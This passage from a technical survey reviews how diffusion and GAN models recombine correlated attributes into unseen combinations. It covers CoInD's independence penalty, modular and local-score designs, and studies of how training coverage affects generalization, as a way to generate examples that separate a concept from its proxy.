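L_CI = E ‖ s(x | A, B) − s(x | A) − s(x | B) + s(x) ‖²

L = L_score + λ L_CI

Here s is the network's score, L_score is the usual diffusion loss, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers derive this loss from an upper bound on the distance between the true distribution for a combination and the one composed from parts. The bound is K₁√L_score + K₂√L_CI, where K₁ and K₂ are constants. They dropped the square roots to make training more stable, which raised the conformity of summed parts in the partial test from 23.44% to 52.38%.

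The four bell curves show how the penalty can reach a missing corner. The data determine the scores at three corners, and a zero penalty makes each of them a sum of parts. Combining the three equations gives

s(+1, +1) = s(+1, −1) + s(−1, +1) − s(−1, −1)

which is the score of a bell curve centred at (+1, +1), as it should be. This is the additive argument that fills a missing cell in a table of means, applied to scores.

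But the two losses can't both reach their minimum. The ordinary loss still trains the part "first attribute is +1" to match the curve at (+1, −1), the only corner where that value occurs. If that match were perfect, a zero penalty at the same corner would require the score for "second attribute is −1" to equal the unconditional score, and the two are not equal. λ is therefore a compromise between the losses. If λ is very large, the network can bring the penalty to zero by giving the same score whatever the labels, because four identical scores cancel. Gaudi and colleagues suggest training an ordinary model first and setting λ to the ratio of its two losses.

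The complete penalty needs a separate network evaluation for each attribute, so the computation grows with the number of attributes. CoInD instead picks two attributes at random in each training step and hides the rest. As published, the algorithm needs four extra evaluations per step, however many attributes there are. The researchers justify this with a theorem for large numbers of attributes, but pairwise independence is in general weaker than full independence. For example, the results of two fair coin flips and whether they match are pairwise independent, but any two of them determine the third. With only two attributes, the two conditions are the same.

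The next table compares ordinary training with CoInD on combinations missing from the training data. The 3D shapes are rendered scenes with six labelled attributes, such as wall colour and object size. The last two rows use photographs of celebrities, with smiling men left out of training.

| Request | Ordinary training | CoInD |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, full label | 33.14% | 68.82% |
| Coloured digits, summed parts | 7.40% | 52.38% |
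| 3D shapes, full label | 95.88% | 99.57% |
| 3D shapes, summed parts | 51.56% | 91.10% |
| Smiling men, full label | 2.51% | 8.63% |
| Smiling men, summed parts | 10.55% | 8.79% |

An ordinary diffusion model, with no penalty, drew nearly all the unseen combinations of 3D shapes correctly (95.88%) when it had the full label. This is hard to reconcile with the circularity argument's third premise, that a generator only reproduces the combinations in its training data. The 2.51% for smiling men fits the premise well. How far ordinary models recombine attributes therefore depends heavily on the attributes and the training set.

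Averages also hide differences between combinations. With CoInD and summed parts, some unseen pairs of digit and colour came out right more than 90% of the time and others almost never, often because the digit took on the colour of a neighbouring training combination. The particular decorrelated example someone needs may be among the failures.

CoInD can also increase variety in attributes that a request leaves unspecified. When the researchers asked models trained on non-uniform data for a 4 without naming a colour, the colours of CoInD's digits had an entropy of 2.63 bits, compared with 1.71 for the ordinary model and a maximum of 3.32 for ten equally common colours. A request for the concept alone is therefore more likely to produce examples without the proxy when the model uses CoInD. The colours of the 4s in the training data have an entropy of about 3 bits, so both models produced less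 varied colours than their data.

### Scores far from the training pictures

Even with CoInD, almost half of the summed requests for unseen digits failed. In *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026) describe two sources of error that remain when the formula is right. They study sums such as the score for a room with a couch, plus the score for a room with a painting, minus the score for an ordinary room, which is usually empty. CoInD uses an equation of the same form to reach the missing corner.

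Some of the error comes from the noise, because the sum of several noisy scores is generally not the score of the noisy combination. The two do agree when each attribute affects its own part of the picture. The rest comes from the network, whose scores are reliable only near its training pictures, and a missing combination may be far from all of them.

To separate the two, Soiffer and colleagues started from a round bell curve. One condition stretched it sideways and another stretched it upward, so the combination should be wide in both directions. The sum has no noise error in this case. The distance between the samples and the target distribution was 0.11 with exact scores and 0.39 with scores learned from 10,000 examples. The researchers then added a Feynman–Kac correction, which runs many samples in parallel and repeatedly copies the most promising ones. It made no difference with exact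 scores, but with learned scores and 256 parallel samples the distance rose to 2.82, because the correction selected samples based on the network's errors.

In the room pictures, fewer than 2% of training examples contained both objects. The summed scores sometimes produced a couch and a painting together, since these occupy different parts of a room. A couch and a coffee table, which need the same floor space, never appeared together, and the pictures were badly warped. Soiffer and colleagues conjecture that no technique applied only at sampling time can efficiently fix ordinary diffusion models in such cases. They haven't proved this, and their evidence from the rooms is sample pictures rather than counts. But the conjecture is consistent with the results on coloured digits, where changing the training worked better than changing the formula. Soiffer and colleagues also found that separate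 models for each condition had larger score errors than one shared model.

### Blond women

The strongest result for CoInD on photographs comes from *Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data*, which uses small pictures of celebrities labeled for gender and blond hair. An ordinary diffusion model trained on all four combinations reached 96.58% conformity. When trained without blond women, it reached 41.33%, and its pictures of blond women sometimes had beards. CoInD raised conformity to 85.43% and cut the divergence from 1.68 to 0.36, about the same as with complete data. Its pictures combined shades of blond from the men with hairstyles from the women.

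This is a weaker test of the circularity argument because both models relied on a program from Stable Diffusion 3, a large text-to-image model, to compress the pictures and restore them. That program had no labels for gender or hair, but its own training pictures very probably included blond women.

The result for smiling men was strikingly different, although there too only one of four combinations was missing. Gaudi and colleagues suggest that a smile is hard to control because it takes up so little of the picture. They also fine-tuned an older version of Stable Diffusion, which had presumably seen many smiling men before. When one prompt covered both attributes, its conformity was 56.57% after ordinary fine-tuning and 58.57% with CoInD. When the parts were summed, CoInD raised it from 14.19% to 49.15%. So the penalty helped most with combining the parts, while broad earlier training had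 already made the single prompt workable.

The researchers then generated 20,000 celebrity pictures, split evenly among the four combinations, and trained a classifier on them to recognise blond hair in real photographs. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on whichever of the four groups it handles worst.

| Training of the classifier | Worst-group accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Overall accuracy |
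|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs, ordinary training | 4.0% | 59.3% | 87.0% |
| Real photographs, best other method | 73.3% | 85.7% | 93.0% |
| Pictures from ordinary diffusion | 55.8% | 79.6% | 90.0% |
| Pictures from CoInD | 80.7% | 84.0% | 84.1% |

The figures for real photographs come from Mahajan and colleagues' paper. The researchers didn't rerun those methods on their own smaller pictures, so the 7.4-point lead over the best of them is less secure than the 24.9-point lead over ordinary diffusion, where only the generator differed. CoInD's pictures also gave the lowest overall accuracy of the four. The researchers attribute this to a trade-off between faithful pictures and independent attributes, which is the conflict between the two losses.

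Training a classifier on pictures from an ordinary diffusion model raised its worst-group accuracy from 4.0% to 55.8%, even though most of that model's pictures failed the conformity test. Some of the gain may come from requesting all four combinations equally often. Nobody checked the pictures before training, and the classifier trained on the requested label even when the picture didn't match it. Discarding the mismatches would have made the data cleaner.

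### What the penalty requires

CoInD needs labels for the proxy as well as the concept. If gender were unlabelled, pictures of blond men would be labelled only "blond", and the penalty would contain no term for gender. The penalty could then fall to zero while the network still drew blond people as men. The method can therefore produce examples that test a suspected proxy, but it can't reveal a proxy that nobody has named. Its list of attributes is also fixed, and adding a new value requires retraining.

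The penalty also assumes that the attributes would be independent in unbiased data. *Spurious Correlations in Diffusion Models and How to Fix Them* (Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) considers only attributes that don't cause one another, and treats their correlation in the training set as a result of how people collected the data. It therefore describes the failure to combine attributes as a form of spurious correlation. If one attribute does influence the other, as age influences grey hair, the penalty forces an independence that doesn't exist. The resulting pictures may still be useful as questions for a person, but they no longer reflect how the attributes occur together in the world.

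Finally, the training combinations must be connected, as they must be for a table of means. If the training set has only red squares and blue circles, a function of the picture can be moved between the colour and shape scores, just as a constant can be moved between the colour and shape effects in a table. Adding this function to the score for "red" and subtracting it from the score for "square" leaves the penalty at zero but changes the composed score for "blue square", so the penalty allows any picture for that combination. The ordinary loss doesn't determine this function either, because "red" and "square" label exactly the same training pictures and so both scores are trained toward the same target. Changing λ can't help, because it only changes the balance between the two losses, and neither contains the missing information.

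## Model designs that help recombination

When two attributes always occur together, a penalty such as CoInD's can't separate them, because the data don't show which aspect of the picture belongs to which label. Designers often know which belongs to which, and they can build that knowledge into the model, for example by giving each attribute its own part of the network or by limiting the pixels that a label can affect.

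### Setting an attribute instead of observing it

In a collection of celebrity photographs, the people with mustaches are men, so a generator that conditions on "mustache" produces images of men. An *intervention* instead sets the attribute regardless of the attributes that usually accompany it, as if mustaches were assigned at random to women as well as men.

*CausalGAN* (Kocaoglu, Snyder and colleagues, 2017) describes an early generator that can do both. It is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce pictures that another network can't distinguish from real ones. The researchers trained it on celebrity photographs with yes-or-no labels and supplied a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, including one from gender to mustache. A label network follows the arrows to generate a set of labels, and a picture network generates a face to match. To intervene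 on "mustache", a user fixes that label and the label network generates the gender as usual, so 58% of the label sets specify a woman.

The training data contain no women with mustaches, but the published samples include some. Kocaoglu and colleagues show pictures but no success rate, so it is unclear how often the model produces this combination. Their proof that the generator produces the right pictures assumes that every combination of labels occurs in the data, which isn't true here. They also note that the model can produce the missing combination when it isn't trained for very long.

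The causal graph in CausalGAN contributes less than the name suggests. It determines how often the system requests each pair of labels, but the image network still has to draw pairs that were missing from its training data, like any other generator with separate labels. People also have to supply the graph. When the researchers reversed every arrow in one version of the graph, the label network still matched the label frequencies in the data almost perfectly, although the reversed graph predicts different effects for interventions. Only one of the four combinations of gender and mustache was missing, so the two labels were only partially correlated.

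### Separate modules for shape, texture and background

Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, separated the attributes inside the picture generator itself. One module draws a mask m, which is 1 where the object is and 0 elsewhere. Another draws the object's texture f, and a third draws the background b. A fixed formula combines them at every pixel:

x = m f + (1 − m) b

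During training, all three modules receive the same class label. Afterwards, a user can give them different labels to request combinations such as a triumphal arch with the texture of an elephant.

The formula doesn't guarantee that each module produces only its intended part of the image. For instance, the texture module could draw the entire image while the mask stays at 1 everywhere. Sauer and Geiger therefore added restrictions. For handwritten digits, the texture module ends in a layer that cuts its output into patches and shuffles them, which destroys any shape but keeps the colours and fine patterns.

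They tested the design on three sets of digits in which colour or texture nearly always matched the digit. They report that none of the recombined pictures had a counterpart in the training data. They then trained classifiers to recognise digits by shape. The table gives accuracy on test pictures with random colours and textures, where guessing would score 10%.

| Training pictures for the classifier | Coloured digits | Coloured digits and backgrounds | Textured digits and backgrounds |
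|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures only | 35.9% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| Originals and ordinary GAN pictures | 40.7% | 10.8% | 10.4% |
| Originals and recombined pictures | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.7% |

These generators had no earlier training on other pictures, so this is strong evidence against the circularity argument's conclusion. The argument's fourth premise, that nothing else informs the generator, is false here because the design includes information about what shape and texture are. The designers had to know that shape and texture differ, but not which one a user cares about. A person could indicate that by labelling the recombined pictures.

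Shuffling would destroy details in photographs, such as the position of an eye, so Sauer and Geiger used other restrictions for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They started each module from BigGAN, a GAN already trained on ImageNet, and used a network that other researchers had trained to find the main object in a picture. The resulting model could combine any three classes, but its pictures were less realistic than BigGAN's. Its Inception score, a standard measure where higher is better, was 130.2, compared with 202.9 for BigGAN. Removing the restriction on texture raised the score to 198.4, but the modules no longer separated the attributes.

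Training on the recombined photographs still made a classifier depend less on backgrounds. After ordinary training, its accuracy was 7.3 percentage points lower with random backgrounds than with typical ones. The gap was 3.3 points when the training included recombined photographs. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell slightly, from 95.6% to 94.2%.

The design assumes that each picture has one clear object in front of a background. Sauer and Geiger note that medical images often don't fit this description, and Reddy objects that a fixed set of modules can't handle an unknown number of attributes. The 2023 survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* also calls the method computationally demanding. The ImageNet version took less than 12 hours to train on one graphics card, but only because BigGAN had already done most of the learning.

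### Scores that depend on only part of the picture

A diffusion model can also keep attributes apart without separate modules, if each label affects only its own region of the picture. Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, describes this with *local conditional scores*. The score has one component for each pixel i, which indicates how that pixel should change. The score is local if this component depends only on a limited set of pixels, N_i, and a limited set of labels, L_i:

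score_i(x | c) = ∂ log p(x_{N_i} | c_{L_i}) / ∂x_i

The pixels in N_i are often neighbours of pixel i, but the definition allows any limited set.

Bradley proves that one version of this property is equivalent to a kind of compositional structure. Suppose each label c_j controls a region M_j and the regions don't overlap. The structure requires the probability of a picture to be a product, with one factor for each active label and one for the remaining pixels:

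p(x | c_1, …, c_k) = p(x_rest) × p(x_{M_1} | c_1) × … × p(x_{M_k} | c_k)

The logarithm turns this product into a sum. Changing a pixel in M_1 affects only the term for M_1, so the score at that pixel depends only on c_1 and the pixels in M_1. Conversely, if the score in each region does not depend on the labels or pixels of the other regions, the log probability must be a sum of separate terms, so the probability is a product. Diffusion adds noise to each pixel independently, so the equivalence holds at every noise level.

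A network that has learned all the factors can therefore compute the correct score for a combination of labels it never saw. But ordinary training doesn't force a network to learn the factors separately, so Bradley tested when networks do.

The tests used CLEVR, a program that renders scenes of simple objects. Models trained on pictures with a few objects had to draw more objects at requested locations. Three of the models had the same architecture and training pictures, and differed only in their labels. Some labels were lists of coordinates, and others were maps that divided the picture into a 16 × 16 grid and marked the cells that contained objects. The table shows the largest number of objects each model could draw, by a standard that tolerates frequent errors.

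| Labels and network | Trained on 1 object | Trained on 1–3 objects | Trained on 1–5 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map of all objects, ordinary network | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| Map of one random object, ordinary network | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| List of all objects, ordinary network | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Map of one random object, local network | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| List of all objects, local network | not tested | 9 | not tested |

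Among the ordinary networks trained on one to three objects, only the one given a complete map generalized well beyond its training data. When asked for seven objects, it drew exactly seven in 808 of 1,024 pictures. The other network received the same locations, to within a grid cell, as a list, so its failure can't be due to missing information.

Bradley measured locality by removing one requested location at a time and recording where the network's prediction changed. At high noise levels, each location in the successful model responded mainly to its own marker. In the two models that failed, locations either didn't respond to any marker or also responded to distant ones.

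This is only a correlation, so Bradley also forced a failing model to be local. The repaired network denoises the picture in overlapping patches of 5 × 5 grid cells, receives only the markers inside each patch, and keeps only the central cell. With the same training pictures and labels, the limit rose from two objects to nine. When the patches were as large as the whole picture, the model failed again, which suggests that locality made the difference. But when asked for nine objects, the repaired network drew exactly nine in only 351 of 1,024 pictures and ten in another 317.

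Even when every training picture contained a single object, the local network could draw up to five in one picture, though some merged. It was therefore recombining parts rather than reproducing a combination from the training data.

### When the concept and its proxy share pixels

The same reasoning suggests when locality would help with a proxy. Suppose every training picture contains a boat and a lighthouse, far apart and in varying places, with a marker for each. A local network learns to draw the boat from patches that contain neither the lighthouse nor its marker, and it learns from other patches what unmarked sea looks like. It should then be able to draw the boat alone, even though the two objects are fully correlated, because the markers show which pixels each label concerns.

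If the lighthouse always stood in the same place, the training images would never show that place empty, and the network might not be able to fill it in without the lighthouse. Locality also helps less when the objects are close together. In the original CoinRun levels the coin was always next to the wall, so a patch large enough to show the whole coin would usually include part of the wall. A network trained on such patches has no examples of a coin in open space.

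Locality in pixels can't separate the colour and shape of one object, because both labels affect the same pixels. Bradley extends the theorem to this case by replacing pixels with learned features. Some features might represent only style and others only content, and the score could be local in those features. However, the network would have to learn the features and how to turn them back into pixels, and the right features change with the noise level.

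The evidence that networks do this is weaker. A CLEVR model trained on one to five objects, with colours as labels instead of locations, could handle requests for up to seven colours, but this result relies on a looser standard and a hand count of 64 pictures. Bradley also examined the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion XL by comparing how different prompts change its internal features. A similarity of 0 would mean that two prompts change the features in unrelated ways, and complete separation would require this for every pair of prompts of different kinds. Prompts of different kinds, such as an animal and an art style, had an average similarity of 0.27 to 0.33, compared with 0.41 to 0.47 for prompts of the same kind, such as two animals. Same-kind similarity was therefore 1.4 to 1.6 times different-kind similarity in the features. It was 1.42 times as high in the finished pictures, so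 the features were at best slightly better separated than the pictures.

Attributes that share pixels need a different kind of restriction. For example, Sauer and Geiger's digit model uses a shuffling layer, which preserves colour but not shape. This works because the designers knew about that difference, and a new pair of attributes would need a new design.

### Discrete and continuous outputs

Some design choices help without containing knowledge of particular attributes. In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of generator. MaskGIT represents a picture as a grid of codes from a fixed list and learns to fill in hidden codes, so its outputs are discrete. DiT, a diffusion model, predicts continuous numbers.

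The researchers used three attributes with two values each, giving eight combinations. For simple flat shapes, the attributes were shape, colour and size. In the 3D scenes, each value is a group of similar colours, shapes or sizes. Training included one base combination and the three that differ from it in one attribute. Of the four missing combinations, three differ from the nearest training combination in one attribute and the fourth differs in two. The table shows how often a classifier found all the requested attributes.

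| Pictures and model | Seen combinations | One attribute changed | Two attributes changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes, DiT | 97.3% | 99.0% | 96.9% |
| Flat shapes, MaskGIT | 85.6% | 52.4% | 0.7% |
| 3D scenes, DiT | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3D scenes, MaskGIT | 95.1% | 67.0% | 30% |

If the effects of the attributes were additive, the four training combinations would determine all the others. For example, the combination furthest from the training data would be the sum of the three combinations that each change one attribute, minus twice the base combination. Both models were trained on all four combinations, but only DiT behaved as though it had learned a similar rule.

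The results on celebrity photographs are less clear. The attributes were gender, hair colour and smiling, with 10,000 training pictures for each of four combinations. Farid and colleagues generated 100 pictures of the combination two attributes away and checked which real photograph each most resembled. The closest photograph showed the requested combination for 27% of DiT's pictures and 21% of MaskGIT's, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. With so few pictures, the difference between the models could easily be luck. A version of the test that used the five closest photographs favoured DiT more strongly, by 36% to 16%. The researchers don't report this test for changes of one attribute.

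DiT also did better on a standard measure of the distance between generated and real photographs, where lower is better. The gap was small on seen combinations (110.0 for DiT and 113.9 for the other model) but larger on unseen ones (118.6 and 162.4). However, this measure doesn't check the attributes directly.

DiT and MaskGIT differ in several ways, so the researchers also tested models with some features of each. Using discrete codes in the program that compresses the pictures made little difference, and neither did hiding parts of the picture during training. A model that predicted continuous values without diffusion did much better than MaskGIT. In another comparison, two models drew flat shapes piece by piece in a fixed order. The discrete one succeeded on 6.2% of requests for the most distant combination, and the continuous one on 46.9%. Continuous outputs therefore help but don't guarantee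 success. Farid and colleagues speculate that continuous training signals make it easier for a network to represent the attributes separately.

Driving videos showed a similar pattern. The researchers excluded right turns by day and left turns by night from training, then gave each model seven frames of such a scene to continue. The closest real video showed the correct combination for 47% and 43% of the diffusion model's continuations, compared with 18% and 14% for the discrete model's.

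Incomplete labels can undo DiT's advantage. When text prompts replaced the exact attribute values for flat shapes, its success on the most distant combination fell from 96.9% to 48.4%. When some training prompts also left out attributes, it fell to 1.6%. Accuracy on seen combinations also dropped, to about 75%, so the prompts made the task harder in general. But a typical error after training with missing labels was to draw a big red triangle, a combination seen in training, instead of a big blue one. When a label omits an attribute, the model infers it from the correlation in the training data, and this also distorts the separate scores that other methods add together.

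### Starting from one example of the missing combination

Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery*, use a trained diffusion model differently. Their method doesn't need a label for each attribute. It starts from one picture of an unseen combination and generates more pictures like it:

1. Add noise to the picture at several levels. From each noisy version, follow the model's score uphill to a peak of probability, which corresponds to a clean, typical picture.
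2. Represent each peak as a bell curve around that picture.
3. Choose a few peaks that together match the original picture well, so that different peaks can account for different pixels.
4. Multiply the chosen curves together, giving each one more weight at the pixels where it fits best, and use the score of the result to guide generation.

An optional last step fine-tunes the model on 256 of the new pictures. The per-pixel weighting resembles Bradley's locality because the digit can come from one peak and the background from another.

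The experiments used handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds, where training covered 120 of 160 combinations, and celebrity faces, where it covered 51 of 74. They compared the generated pictures with real pictures of the same combination, excluding the starting example. The table gives the F1 score, which is high only if the generated pictures both look like the real ones and cover their variety.

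| Method | Digits | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Use the most similar trained combination | 6.5% | 1.5% |
| Add random variation to the example | 0.0% | 20.2% |
| Combine peaks | 63.0% | 15.6% |
| Combine peaks, then fine-tune | 76.3% | 24.7% |

The method worked much better on digits than on faces. On faces, combining peaks scored lower than adding random variation to the example, and fine-tuning gave it only a small lead. Its pictures resembled real photographs of the combination more often (74.5% against 48.2%) but covered less of their variety.

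The starting picture is already an example of the missing combination, which the circularity argument says a generator can't produce. Wang and colleagues also assume that the model knows the separate attributes, which it had seen in many other combinations. Their results therefore don't show that a model could produce the missing combination unaided if the attributes were fully correlated in its training data. Someone who has such a picture can also simply ask a person to label it. The extra pictures are useful after that, when a classifier needs many varied examples to learn from the label.

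## How many combinations a model must see

Wang and colleagues trained their models on most of the combinations before having them produce a new one. When training data is this varied, an ordinary diffusion model may recombine attributes without any special design. Two 2026 studies measured how much variety it needs. Both used rendered pictures, so the researchers knew exactly which combinations each model had been trained on.

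### More combinations or more pictures of each

*Coverage* is the share of all possible combinations that appear in the training data, and *density* is the number of training pictures per combination. With a fixed number of training pictures, raising one lowers the other. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, compared the two using the Visual Generative Lab, their system for drawing simple shapes and checking generated pictures by fixed rules. For example, a program checks colour by averaging the colour inside the object and finding the closest colour used in training. Correctly drawn pictures always pass these checks.

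The main comparison used four shapes and eight colours, which give 32 combinations. The researchers trained small diffusion models on 8, 16 or 24 of them, with 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 pictures in total, so each combination had between 208 and 1,875 pictures. They then requested the combinations left out of training and counted a picture as correct only if both its shape and its colour were right.

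Training on more combinations raised accuracy at every total number of pictures, even though each combination then had fewer pictures. Adding more pictures of the same combinations did not consistently raise accuracy. With about 15,000 pictures, average accuracy on unseen combinations was 38.4% after training on 8 combinations, 89.6% after 16 and 100% after 24.

The lowest of these averages comes from three training runs whose standard deviation was also 38.4 points, so the same data can produce a fairly good generator or a nearly useless one, depending on chance. Someone who needs only a few decorrelated examples might therefore benefit from training several models and checking what each one generates.

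The choice of combinations mattered less than their number. Five random selections of 16 combinations, with one run each, gave 100% four times and 87.5% once. Three runs on a single selection varied more, from 68.8% to 100%.

### How many partners each value needs

Sethi and colleagues also varied the number of shapes and colours, again with about 15,000 pictures each time. The table shows how many colours, on average, each shape appeared with in training, and how many shapes each colour appeared with.

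| Shapes and colours | Combinations seen | Colours per shape | Shapes per colour | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 8 | 8 of 32 | 2 | 1 | 38.4% |
| 8 and 8 | 16 of 64 | 2 | 2 | 42.0% |
| 4 and 16 | 16 of 64 | 4 | 1 | 59.1% |
| 4 and 8 | 16 of 32 | 4 | 2 | 89.6% |
| 8 and 16 | 32 of 128 | 4 | 2 | 100% |
| 8 and 8 | 32 of 64 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Six other settings | 50% or 75% | 6 to 12 | 2 to 6 | 100% |

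Accuracy was near 40% with two colours per shape and 100% with six or more. The number of shapes per colour seems to matter too, because among the settings with four colours per shape, accuracy was much lower when each colour had only one shape. However, twelve settings are too few to separate these effects from that of the total number of combinations, which predicts accuracy almost as well as the number of colours per shape. Five of the settings, including the one with 32 of 128 combinations, had only one run.

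### Some pairs of attributes are harder than others

The next experiment covered more kinds of attribute. The table gives the accuracy for each attribute separately on unseen combinations, averaged over six runs.

| Pair | Attribute checked | 25% coverage | 50% coverage | 75% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | Shape | 93.2% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Colour and position | Colour | 97.4% | 100% | 100% |
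| Colour and count | Count | 38.2% | 37.7% | 97.4% |
| Position and size | Size | 46.3% | 96.0% | 99.7% |
| Position and shape | Shape | 12.9% | 54.6% | 100% |
| Position and rotation | Rotation | 5.6% | 73.8% | 100% |
| Size and shape | Size | 26.2% | 50.5% | 72.3% |
| Shape and count | Shape | 13.3% | 13.7% | 10.0% |
| Shape and count | Count | 69.6% | 83.7% | 46.4% |

Every combination had the same number of pictures here, so higher coverage also meant more pictures and longer training. Unlike the experiment with fixed budgets, this table therefore can't show that coverage alone caused the differences in results. It does show that the coverage a model needs depends on the attributes. Half the combinations were enough for position and size, but colour and count improved only between 50% and 75% coverage.

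Results for shape and count stayed poor throughout, partly because of how the researchers scored the pictures. In 79% of the pictures at the highest coverage, neighbouring objects touched, and the scoring program treated them as one blob that matched no shape. The model had learned its training combinations perfectly, so the touching is a real failure, but a person might still recognise some of the shapes. Some failures for size and shape were also near misses. At 75% coverage, two thirds of the wrong sizes were triangles about 8% too large, when the scoring rule allowed an error of about 5%.

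At 25% coverage, the models got colour and shape right far more often in this experiment than in the one with fixed budgets. With only about 3,400 training pictures, they got the shape right 93.2% of the time and the colour right 94.5% of the time. The reason may be that the researchers added combinations until every value occurred, which raised the number from 8 to 11. Additive effects determine the rest of the table if the combinations connect all four shapes and eight colours, which takes at least 11 combinations. Sethi and colleagues don't report whether these 11 connect them, and the two experiments also differed in their training settings.

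### Unseen pairings and unseen values

All of these requests were for new pairings of values the models had seen in training. The same kind of model does much worse when asked for a value outside the training range. After training on circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels, models drew intermediate sizes correctly 96.8% of the time but sizes outside the range only 51.5% of the time. They usually managed radii up to about 4 pixels above the range and 2 below it. Models trained on pictures of two to seven circles averaged 52.5% when asked for zero, one, eight or nine. Bradley also found that models only sometimes draw more objects than they saw in training. Enlarging the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 pictures didn't reliably help with any of the attributes tested.

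In one experiment with 75% coverage of position and size, models drew the right size for 99.7% of unseen pairings but only 21.8% of requests with an unseen size. An unseen position was worse because it also disrupted other attributes, and accuracy on familiar sizes fell to 8.9%.

Some decorrelated examples contain both an unseen pairing and an unseen value. For example, a coin in the middle of a CoinRun level pairs "coin" with "no end wall" for the first time, and also puts the coin at a position where no training picture had one. A generator that recombines familiar values well could still fail to produce such an example.

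### Missing diagonals in a ten-by-ten table

Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, studied scenes with more than one object. Their dataset, MOSAIC, contains rendered scenes for three tasks, and each task has a table of 100 combinations:

- Attribution pairs ten colours for a sphere with the same ten colours for a cube.
- Counting pairs ten colours with one to ten spheres.
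- Spatial relations pairs ten colours for a sphere with ten directions in which it can lie from a brown sphere.

The researchers left out whole diagonals of each table, wrapping each diagonal around to the opposite side when it reached an edge, so every value lost the same number of partners. Leaving out zero, one, three, five or eight diagonals gave each value ten, nine, seven, five or two partners, respectively. The training set had about 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 pictures at every level of coverage. In the largest set, each pair had 1,000 pictures when the table was complete and 5,000 when only two diagonals remained.

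Jeong and colleagues trained two types of diffusion model with about 90 million parameters each and used classifiers to judge the models' outputs. The classifiers were right more than 99.9% of the time on real scenes that had passed through the models' compression program.

On combinations from the training data, accuracy stayed high for colour pairs and spatial relations, but counting was less reliable. On unseen combinations, accuracy fell in all three tasks as more diagonals were missing. Colour attribution did best, followed by counting and then spatial relations. Comparisons between levels call for caution because the missing pairs also changed. With one diagonal missing, for instance, the colour test used only spheres and cubes of the same colour.

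When half of each table was missing, wrong colours were usually similar to the requested ones, such as red or blue instead of purple, and wrong counts were usually off by one. But wrong directions showed no clear pattern, so the models seem to have learned less about direction as a separate property.

Larger training sets improved accuracy on unseen combinations, but accuracy still fell as more combinations were left out of training. Longer training didn't stop the decline either, because accuracy levelled off. The researchers also tried replacing the part of the model that processes the labels, either with one trained to keep different values apart or with the text encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Both changes improved accuracy somewhat but didn't stop the decline. Restricting objects to fixed areas of the picture helped with counts and directions but made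 colours worse, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

A further experiment used pairs of more realistic objects, such as a dog and a couch, with varied camera distances and some objects partly hidden. Each scene contained two of ten kinds of object, and the models had to draw pairs that never occurred together in training. Accuracy on these pairs again fell quickly as more diagonals were missing. The models often drew only one object or drew the wrong second object. This failure can be useful when the proxy is an object in the scene, because a model that draws one of two correlated objects without the other has produced a decorrelated example. But Jeong and colleagues always requested two objects, and they don't report whether the images with only one object showed a requested object cleanly.

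### Why new combinations help more than new pictures

Adding more pictures of a familiar combination doesn't stop a network from fitting it the wrong way. If navy occurs only on circles, the network can infer "circle" from the colour label. Training on navy squares as well would penalize this shortcut, and each new pairing removes some shortcuts of this kind.

Sethi and colleagues found no consistent gain from increasing the number of pictures from 5,000 to 15,000, whereas Jeong and colleagues found improvements between 10,000 and 100,000. A likely reason for the difference is that MOSAIC's scenes are harder to learn even when no combination is missing. In a simpler version of the counting task, where every count occurred in training, models did well with 2,000 pictures by memorizing them, did badly with 10,000 or 50,000, and recovered with 100,000. More pictures can therefore help a model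 learn what "seven" looks like, but they are a poor substitute for examples of seven in several colours.

If effects were additive, low coverage would be enough, because even the 20 pairs in MOSAIC's last two diagonals connect the whole table. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) similarly prove that two partners per value are enough for a classifier if its internal representation of a picture is a sum of one part for each attribute and the parts are sufficiently distinct.

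But a network seems to need many combinations to learn such a description. Uselis and colleagues trained classifiers from scratch on different shares of the possible combinations. With less than about 10%, accuracy on unseen combinations was no better than guessing. With 25% to 75%, accuracy reached 60% to 80%, and the internal descriptions were only partly additive. Only above 75% were they strongly additive, and accuracy then passed 90% on most datasets. This could explain why Gaudi and colleagues' ordinary diffusion model succeeded on only a third of unseen coloured digits, although its 19 training combinations connected the whole table.

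Training data with three or more attributes don't need to contain every full combination. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) describes a set of 16 training tasks that contains every pair of instruction values exactly once. Covering the pairs was associated with success on new tasks. When demonstrations were limited, concentrating them on such a set worked better than spreading them over all the tasks. This suggests that a concept and its proxy need to vary relative to each other, but not in every setting. Varying the other attributes doesn't make up for a missing combination of the concept and its proxy.

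### When each value has only one partner

Both 2026 studies deal mainly with partial correlation. MOSAIC also has a version with skewed data, in which the most common value has about 7.5 times as many pictures as the rarest. The skew made much less difference than the size of the training set or the complexity of the scenes. However, the skew makes some values rare without making particular values go together, so it doesn't test imbalanced correlation.

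Neither study tests full correlation, the case that matters most when the goal is ambiguous. Leaving out a ninth diagonal in MOSAIC would have produced full correlation.

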